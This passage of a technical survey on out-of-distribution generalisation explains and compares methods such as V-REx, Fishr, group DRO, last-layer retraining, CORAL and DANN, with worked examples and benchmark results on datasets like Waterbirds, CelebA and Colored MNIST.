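IRM cannot help if the relation between the whole input and the label is already the same in every domain, because keeping the whole input then satisfies the condition, and ERM can already do that. Colored MNIST avoids this problem only because some of its labels are flipped. When shape and colour disagree, the label follows colour in 57% of cases in one training domain, 75% in the other and 4% in the target, so the correct prediction for the same image changes. For photographs labelled by people, as in the dog example, the relation is usually more stable. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ERM has "great chances of succeeding" at such tasks.

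Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a method that can also respond to pure covariate shift. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises differences in loss between the training domains:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ).

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, while the shape rule has 25% in both. If the error rate were used as the loss, V-REx would favour the shape rule for any β above 80, accepting a higher training loss because it is more even across the domains.

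The word "extrapolation" refers to the method's use of negative weights when combining the training domains. Non-negative weights that add up to 1 can only produce colour error rates between 10% and 20%, but a weight of 8 on the 20% domain and −7 on the 10% domain gives 90%, the rate in the target domain. A predictor with equal losses in both training domains keeps that loss under any weights that add up to 1.

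Equal losses are the wrong goal when some domains are noisier than others, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. Their method may then make predictions worse in the easy domains just to match the hard ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works through a regression like the one that introduced IRM. For the prediction β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, the expected squared error is

(1 − β₁ − β₂)²σ₁² + (1 − β₂)²σ_Y² + β₂²σ₂²,

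where σ₁² is the variance of X₁, and σ_Y² and σ₂² are the noise variances of Y and X₂.

| What differs between domains | Solution with equal losses |
|---|---|
| Noise in X₂ | Uses only X₁, the cause |
| Noise in Y | Uses only X₂, the effect |
| Variance of X₁ and noise in Y | Uses only X₂, the effect |
| Noise in X₂ and noise in Y | None |

In the original IRM example, the variance of X₁ and the noise in Y change together, so a strong V-REx penalty would select X₂, which IRM is meant to discard. V-REx does better when the inputs shift but the noise stays constant. Krueger and colleagues report that it beat IRM on modified versions of Colored MNIST and on simulated robot tasks. Neither penalty is safer in general, and choosing between them requires knowing what kind of shift to expect.

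In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical basis and replaced the variance in its penalty with the square root of the variance. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their results on the failure of invariant risk minimisation also apply to both penalties.

### Fishr

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare the domains through their gradients. Each training example has its own gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change it would make to the network's parameters. For each domain e, Fishr calculates the variance of these gradients, parameter by parameter, as a vector vₑ. It then adds the penalty

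(λ/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v‖²

to the average training loss, where m is the number of domains and v is the average of the vectors. To save computation, the method can use only the parameters of the final layer.

Part of this penalty resembles V-REx. In a binary classifier, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the final bias is the predicted probability minus the label. Averaging its square gives the mean squared error, so matching that average across domains makes their errors more similar. The gradients for the other parameters add information about which features the errors depend on.

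Gradient variance also approximates the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises when a parameter changes. If the loss is flat in one domain and steep in another, a small change to the network may do damage only in the second. Ramé and colleagues argue that matching the curvature across domains favours solutions that work for the same reasons in each. Their argument uses a quadratic approximation near a point that is a minimum in every training domain, so it applies only to those domains and guarantees nothing about a new one.

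"Fishr: Invariant Gradient Variances for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" reports that, of the methods compared, only Fishr beat ERM on all of PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. This is stronger evidence than a result on coloured digits, though it comes from the method's inventors.

In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticise gradient matching for letting the training direction swing between domains. They observed this on Colored MNIST and PACS with Fish, an earlier method that aligns the domains' average gradients. They extend the criticism to Fishr, but their formula treats Fishr as matching average gradients too, so it is less clear that the criticism applies. Their own method trains a copy of the network on each domain, then combines the resulting weight changes while staying close to their plain average.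 They describe its results on the standard datasets as competitive.

### When the network fits its training data

Like sample weights, all these penalties can have little effect once a large network fits its training data. When the loss is close to zero in every domain, the differences in loss that V-REx penalises are also close to zero, as are the individual gradients that Fishr uses.

The IRMv1 penalty fades in the same way. With labels of +1 and −1 and the cross-entropy loss, an example contributes

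−m / (1 + eᵐ)

to the slope, where m is the output multiplied by the label. At m = 1 this is −0.27, and at m = 10 it is −0.00045. If every example had m = 10, the squared slope would be about 0.0000002, and even λ = 10,000 would add only 0.002 to the loss in each domain. The penalty would be just as small for a network that relied on colour and memorised the exceptions.

Like the weights, a penalty can still have an effect before the network fits all its training data. In Colored MNIST, the IRM network classified only 70.8% of the training images correctly, so IRM's success there is weak evidence of how the penalty behaves in a network that fits them all.

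A related failure can occur without memorisation, when the invariant features completely determine the label. A predictor can then have almost no loss in any training domain and still give some weight to a spurious feature. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes a fix by Ahuja and colleagues (2021), who limit how much information the features may carry by adding an information bottleneck to IRM. This favours dropping a spurious feature that adds nothing to the prediction, but the method still relies on the training domains to identify which features are spurious.

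## Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a network to minimise its loss on the worst group of examples instead of its average loss. Like IRM, it needs extra labels for the training data, but these usually name a combination of class and suspected shortcut, such as "dog on grass", instead of a domain. In the earlier dog example, the background rule misclassifies every dog on grass and every cat in water. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, against 85% for the shape rule, so group DRO favours shape.

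Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the idea to large networks. For a model f with parameters θ, and n_g training examples in group g, the objective is to

minimise over θ: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the worst-group loss is low, the loss is therefore also low on every test set that mixes the same groups in new proportions. This guarantee does not extend to a group that is missing from the training data, such as the held-out domain in a test on PACS. The model needs group labels only in training, because it predicts from the image alone.

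### Waterbirds and CelebA

To build Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

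| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on each background, which gives a more precise accuracy for the rare groups.

CelebA consists of portraits of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Gender is the shortcut, because women make up over 94% of the blond people in the training images (*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025). The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

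Sagawa and colleagues also used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions, so a network can use them as a shortcut.

### The online update

Calculating every group's loss on the whole dataset at each step would be slow. Group DRO instead keeps a weight q_g for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

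1. Choose a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η·ℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by q_g.

For example, let η = 0.5 and let the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25. The first example drawn is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises to 0.25 × e¹ = 0.680, and dividing by the new sum of 1.430 gives 0.475. The second is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, which multiplies that group's weight by only e^0.05 = 1.05.

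| Group | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.182 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

The update multiplies the first bird's gradient by 0.475 and the second's by 0.182. If the loss on waterbirds on land stays high, that group's weight keeps growing exponentially. Once the network improves on this group, the other groups' weights catch up.

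Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that the error of their own version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but the proof requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. The extra computation adds less than 5% to training time.

### Why regularisation decided the outcome

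Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language network, on MultiNLI. They compared three ways of training:

- With standard settings, they trained until the network fitted the training data.
- With a strong weight penalty, they added λ‖θ‖² to the loss and raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.
- With early stopping, they trained for one pass through the images instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and for three passes instead of 20 on MultiNLI.

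The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
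| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The worst group's loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had little left to correct, much as sample weights lose their effect in a network that fits its data. The failure appeared only on new images. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 99.9% in training but 41.1% in testing. Under these settings, the two methods had similar worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' description of the methods as performing similarly is therefore accurate only for the first two datasets.

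With a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, and misclassifying them barely raises the average loss, which ERM minimises. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing. Group DRO kept it at 97.5% in training, and because the penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, it was still 84.6% in testing. Strong regularisation therefore lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy but raised group DRO's. The type of regularisation also mattered, since stronger penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

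Small groups still lost more accuracy on new images than large ones. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

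A simpler remedy is to draw equally often from every group and leave the weights fixed. After tuning all three methods for worst-group accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues obtained these results:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO's remaining lead on CelebA is uncertain because the two figures have standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points. The MultiNLI result is stronger evidence for changing the weights during training, since equal sampling did worse than ERM there. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for non-convex losses there may be no fixed weights that match group DRO. In their example with two data points, a compromise solution has a worst loss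 of 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network trains. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that this is often unnecessary, because a network trained with ERM may have learned the right features but given them too little weight in its final layer.

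A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background. A network trained on balanced backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%. Even a network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land reached 94% on the grey images, but just 38.4% on the originals.

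In these networks, the output for a whole image is close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes +1 for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −1.2. The total for a waterbird on land is −0.2, so the network predicts "landbird". If the background's contribution shrinks to −0.1, the total becomes +0.9 and the prediction is correct, with no change to the features.

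Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), changes only these final weights:

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and compute the features of a held-out set that has group labels.
3. Keep all the examples of the smallest group in that set, and draw equally many from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that removes features of little use.
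5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, the balanced set has only about 500 images for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. One of the datasets is CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

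| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

DFR performed about as well as group DRO on three datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. It doesn't need group labels for the training set, and its second stage takes minutes on a single GPU.

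However, the good features for Waterbirds come largely from pretraining on ImageNet. DFR reached only 53.9% when Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network from random parameters, but 88.7% when they used the ImageNet features without further training on Waterbirds. CelebA is better evidence that ERM itself learns useful features, because DFR reached 85.0% there without pretraining and only 73.1% with unmodified ImageNet features.

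Retraining the last layer also cannot recover a feature that the network never learned well. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. If as few as 1% of the training images broke the usual pairing of digit and vehicle, a new last layer could identify the vehicle accurately, but not if every image followed the pairing. They also tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture. On images whose shape and texture came from different classes, the network predicted the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

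### Held-out data and group balance

Retraining the last layer works better on images that the network has not already fitted. On CelebA, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 80.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the layer on balanced images from the training set, and 88.3% when they used held-out ones. A likely reason is that the network had fitted the few blond men in its training set, so those images no longer showed how it treats new ones. When they left blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to retrain the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0%.

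Later work found that retraining sometimes helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, suggesting that the procedure itself might counter shortcuts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for training and retraining. Retraining brought clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the balance was worse. Its accuracy also closely followed that of a whole network trained with ERM on data with the same balance, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The balanced data therefore explain most of DFR's success, and retraining a single layer has the practical advantage that only a small set needs to be balanced.

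The same explanation covers methods that retrain without group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

β_y · exp(−γp),

where p is the probability that the ERM network gave the correct class, β_y corrects for class size and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.20 counts about 20 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. Examples that break the shortcut tend to have a low p, so the weights partly balance the groups. Hill and colleagues expect DFR, with its exact balance, to remain the probable upper limit for such methods.

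### The cost of group labels

The benchmarks make group labels look easier to get than they are. Sagawa and colleagues chose the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, CelebA comes with gender labels, and a short list of words is enough to label the groups in MultiNLI. For other datasets, someone must first discover the shortcut and then label examples for it. DFR needs fewer labels than group DRO, but examples from rare groups are still hard to find. To collect 100 blond men from pictures like those in CelebA, an annotator would have to look through about 12,000 random pictures, or about 1,700 pictures already labelled as blond.

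Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

Other methods infer the groups. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes two of them:

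- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a heavily regularised network with ERM and treats the training examples it misclassifies as the minority. It then trains a second network in which those examples appear more often.
- GEORGE trains a network with ERM, clusters the features of the training examples and runs group DRO on the clusters.

JTT's first network will also misclassify many examples with wrong labels, so the second network sees more of those too. Two further methods are Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), which finds minority examples much as JTT does and trains the second network to ignore the shortcut in its features, and Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which learns from a group-labelled validation set how to label the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies:

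| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| CnC | 88.5 | 88.8 | – | 68.9 |
| SSA | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

These results are much better than ERM's and often close to group DRO's. But JTT and CnC still use group labels in the validation set to choose their settings, and SSA also learns from them. Without such labels, the obvious criterion is average validation accuracy, but this favours ERM. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, ERM had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets.

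Even with group labels, a realistic validation set may be too small for tuning. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same imbalance as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and one image would change that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to avoid this, and they warn that tuning would otherwise be noisier.

Some newer methods reportedly need no group labels. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), one of them, DISC, has 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, four points below DFR. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, DISC has 73.5% and DFR 72.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The figures for DFR and CnC on Waterbirds and CelebA are largely identical to those published by Kirichenko and colleagues, so they are probably not a new replication.

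Groups are still hard to infer accurately. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group labels are rarely available, and tests SpRAy, a method that looks for shortcuts by clustering maps of the pixels behind each prediction. In the worst case, only 20% of the labels SpRAy produced for a minority group were correct. Most evidence on worst-group methods also comes from the same few datasets and fairly small networks. For instance, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which includes group DRO among its baselines, uses ResNet-50 and BERT. Hill and colleagues repeated their Waterbirds and CelebA experiments with a transformer and found the same pattern, but the transformer was about the same size as ResNet-50.

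## Matching features across domains: CORAL and DANN

Feature matching trains a network so that its features have the same distribution in every domain. If the features of photos and cartoons look alike, a classifier that works on both may also work on sketches. CORAL and DANN, two widely used methods of this kind, need a domain label for each training image, which is usually easier to get than the group labels that group DRO needs. Both add a term with a tunable weight λ to the training loss.

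Both methods come from domain adaptation, where a network can match the source domain to unlabelled images from the target. In domain generalisation it can only match the source domains to one another, by summing the CORAL loss over all pairs of domains or training DANN's domain classifier to tell all of them apart. Matching the features of photos, art and cartoons does not guarantee that the features of sketches will match them too. The original experiments therefore tested matching under easier conditions.

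### CORAL

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariance matrices of the features in two domains, C₁ and C₂. For d features the loss is

‖C₁ − C₂‖²_F / (4d²),

where the squared Frobenius norm is again the sum of the squared entries. Here is an example with two features:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of feature 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
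| Covariance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The covariance appears twice in each matrix, so the sum of squares is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the loss is 6/16 = 0.375.

A network can reduce the CORAL loss to zero by giving every image the same features. Halving all the features divides the loss by 16, even though the domains differ just as much relative to the new scale. Sun and Saenko therefore minimise the classification loss plus λ times the CORAL loss, so that the features still have to separate the classes. They set λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

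They tested the method on Office, which has images of 31 kinds of office object from three domains: Amazon product pictures, DSLR photos and webcam images. Over the six pairs of source and target, average accuracy rose from 70.1% without adaptation to 72.1% with CORAL. Most of the gain came from the two pairs with Amazon as the source. From Amazon to webcam, for example, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.4%. Without the CORAL loss, the distance between the two domains' covariances grew to at least 100 times as large during training. On split 1 of NICO++, CORAL beat plain training by 1.6 points, which suggests that matching can also help a little when the target is unseen.

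### DANN

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, let a second classifier find the differences between domains. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts: a feature extractor, a label classifier and a domain classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch, half from the source and half from the target, and compute the features.
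2. Predict the class of each source image, and calculate the classification loss L_y.
3. Predict the domain of every image, and calculate the domain loss L_d.
4. Update the label classifier to reduce L_y, and the domain classifier to reduce L_d.
5. Update the feature extractor to reduce L_y and increase L_d.

For the extractor's parameters θ and a learning rate μ, the last update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ).

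The minus sign before λ comes from a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient during backpropagation.

Suppose increasing one parameter changes L_y at a rate of −0.5 and L_d at a rate of −0.8. Ordinary training would increase the parameter to reduce L_y. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, so DANN decreases the parameter, because increasing it would lower L_d more than L_y. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.1, so DANN increases the parameter.

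In the image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier gives a noisy signal early in training. The table shows target accuracy in per cent. SVHN consists of house numbers from street photographs.

| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.25 | 76.66 | 95.96 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.74 | 91.09 | 92.20 |
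| SVHN to MNIST | 54.90 | 73.85 | 99.42 |
| Synthetic to real road signs | 79.00 | 88.65 | 99.80 |

DANN closed between 43% and 80% of the gap to a network trained on labelled target images, but it failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. On the Amazon-to-webcam task in Office, it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0%, a larger gain than CORAL's. However, the two papers' baselines differ, and Sun and Saenko left DANN out of their comparison.

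The gains were much smaller on Amazon product reviews, where networks had to tell good ratings from bad ones across four kinds of product. Over twelve pairs of domains, DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy and an ordinary network 76.1%. To choose λ for the reviews without target labels, Ganin and colleagues trained a network and used it to label the target reviews. They then trained a second network on those labels and tested it on labelled source reviews. This procedure still needs target data, so it can't be used for domain generalisation.

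### Why CORAL may be easier to train

Suppose the domain classifier's output favours the correct domain by a margin m. The size of the gradient of its loss with respect to that output is

1 / (1 + eᵐ),

which is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.000045 at m = 10. A confident domain classifier therefore sends almost no gradient to the features, even though the domains are then easy to tell apart. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, describes gradient reversal as vulnerable to this problem. Outliers can cause the opposite one. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, cites earlier work in which very large gradients from outliers made training unstable, and which limited their size as a remedy.

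The CORAL gradient is proportional to C₁ − C₂, so for features of a given scale it is large when the covariances are far apart and shrinks as they become more similar. CORAL also has no second network that must be trained in balance with the first. With DANN, a high domain loss may mean that the features match, or only that the domain classifier is poor. Sun and Saenko call their method much simpler to optimise than DANN, but they did not test this.

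CORAL's simpler loss misses some differences between domains that DANN's domain classifier could learn to detect. Adding a constant to a feature in one domain does not change its covariances, so it does not change the published CORAL loss. The loss also cannot distinguish a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal chance from a normally distributed one with variance 1. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a later chapter on CORAL, acknowledges that the method may not preserve higher-order structure, but reports that it works fairly well in practice.

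### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The theoretical case for matching comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for the limited sample size, they prove that for every classifier h of a given type,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + J.

D, the covariate shift from the NICO++ bound, is the largest possible difference between the domains in how often two classifiers disagree. J is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

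To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves J. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. This rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to J, so the target error of h is at most its source error plus D plus J. With a source error of 5%, D = 10% and J = 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

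Ordinary training reduces the source error, and matching features is meant to reduce the divergence D between source and target. The accuracy of DANN's domain classifier gives a rough measure of how far apart the domains are, because the classifier can do no better than chance when their features match. But in domain generalisation, matching the source domains to one another does not control D for an unseen target.

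A large D also does not imply a large error, since the bound is only an upper limit. On the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues found that features from an autoencoder trained on noisy copies of the inputs made the domains easier to tell apart than the original data did. Yet these features raised the ordinary network's average accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. Adding DANN raised it to 81.3%.

The larger gap in the argument is J. Once a network has computed its features, J depends on what a classifier can do with those features, and matching can make it worse. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a single input x:

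| | Range of x | Label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | x is above −0.5 |
| Target | 1 to 2 | x is below 1.5 |

A classifier that outputs 1 when x is between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains. If the feature is x + 1 in the source and x − 1 in the target, it is evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both, so the feature distributions match perfectly. But feature values above 0.5 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the labels are reversed for values below 0.5. Any prediction a classifier makes from this feature is therefore wrong in one of the domains, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

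Colored MNIST has a similar problem. About half the images are red in every domain, including the target, so the distribution of colour already matches. Neither CORAL nor DANN would penalise a network that used only colour, although such a network fails on the target. IRM can detect the problem because it compares how features relate to the label across domains, whereas CORAL and DANN compare only the features.

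### When class proportions differ

Matching can also fail even when each class looks the same in both domains. Suppose the source has equal numbers of dogs and cats, while 80% of the target images show dogs. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the classifier will predict "dog" equally often in both.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 500 | 800 |
| Cats | 500 | 200 |
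| Predicted dogs, if the source predictions are perfect | 500 | 500 |
| Fewest possible errors | 0 | 300 |

At least 30% of the target predictions are therefore wrong. Without matching, a feature that identified dogs would allow perfect predictions in both domains. But dogs are more common in the target, so this feature also helps to identify the domain, and DANN penalises it.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. If ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, then

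ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²,

provided that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Here d_Y is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and d_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the dog example with perfect matching, this bound is only 3.7%, far below the 30% from counting, but it also covers imperfect matching. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that the bound is empty when the class proportions are equal, even though DANN can still fail in that case.

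CORAL is a weaker constraint and may cause less of this harm. It still penalises a feature that is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, because the feature's variance is 1 in the source and 0.64 in the target. But if the source had 20% dogs and the target 80%, both variances would be 0.64 and the CORAL loss would be zero.

In domain generalisation, the conflict can at least be detected during training, because all the source domains have labels. If two source domains had these proportions, perfect matching would force their error rates to add up to at least 30%, and the classification loss would counteract the matching. In domain adaptation, the errors fall on unlabelled target images, so they go undetected during training.

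Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on three digit datasets with somewhat different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits their theory but could also be ordinary overfitting. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar slight decline on Office, and it was worse without the domain classifier.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They kept only 30% of the source images in half of the classes, so that class proportions differed between the domains. On digits, DANN's accuracy fell from 93.15% to 83.24%, while the accuracy of a network without adaptation fell only from 77.17% to 75.67%.

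Their remedy is to weight each source image by its class's share of the target divided by its share of the source. In the dog example the weights are 1.6 for dogs and 0.4 for cats, which gives the weighted source the same proportions as the target. The true weights are unknown without target labels, but one can estimate them from the classifier's error rates on the source and its predictions on the target. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of each class in the source and predicts "dog" for 74% of the target images. The target must then be 80% dogs, since 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. This calculation assumes that the features of each class look the same in both domains.

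The table gives target accuracy in per cent with the altered class proportions. VisDA is a test of transfer from synthetic to real images.

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.67 | 49.02 | 51.34 |
| DANN | 83.24 | 52.85 | 51.83 |
| DANN with estimated weights | 92.5 | 60.18 | 57.61 |
| DANN with true weights | 94.46 | 62.10 | 60.87 |

On Office-Home, DANN gave almost no benefit until Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights. All the scores are the best test accuracy reached during training, so they are higher than someone without target labels could expect. Reporting the best accuracy probably favoured plain DANN, whose accuracy on the altered digits declined as training went on.

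### Matching each class separately

Domain generalisation offers a more direct remedy, because the labels make it possible to match dogs with dogs and cats with cats. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, give a bound that supports this. The loss on a held-out domain is at most the loss on the other domains plus two terms:

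- The first adds up, over all classes, the change in the class's proportion multiplied by the loss on that class in the other domains.
- The second measures how far the features of each class move between the held-out domain and the others.

A change in class proportions does little harm if every class has a low loss in the training domains and each class's features stay the same. In the dog example, a feature that identifies dogs makes both terms zero.

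Yeom and colleagues' method, RC-Align, pulls the features of each image towards the average features of its class in the other domains. During training it also holds out one source domain at a time, to check that the matching carries over to that domain. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on data with very uneven class sizes.

However, their theoretical link between this matching loss and the bound is uninformative. They prove that the features move by at most the sum of the matching loss, the scatter within classes and the diameter of the feature space. No movement can exceed the diameter, so this holds whatever the matching loss is. The only support for RC-Align is therefore its experiments, reported in a preprint by the method's own developers.

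## Data augmentation

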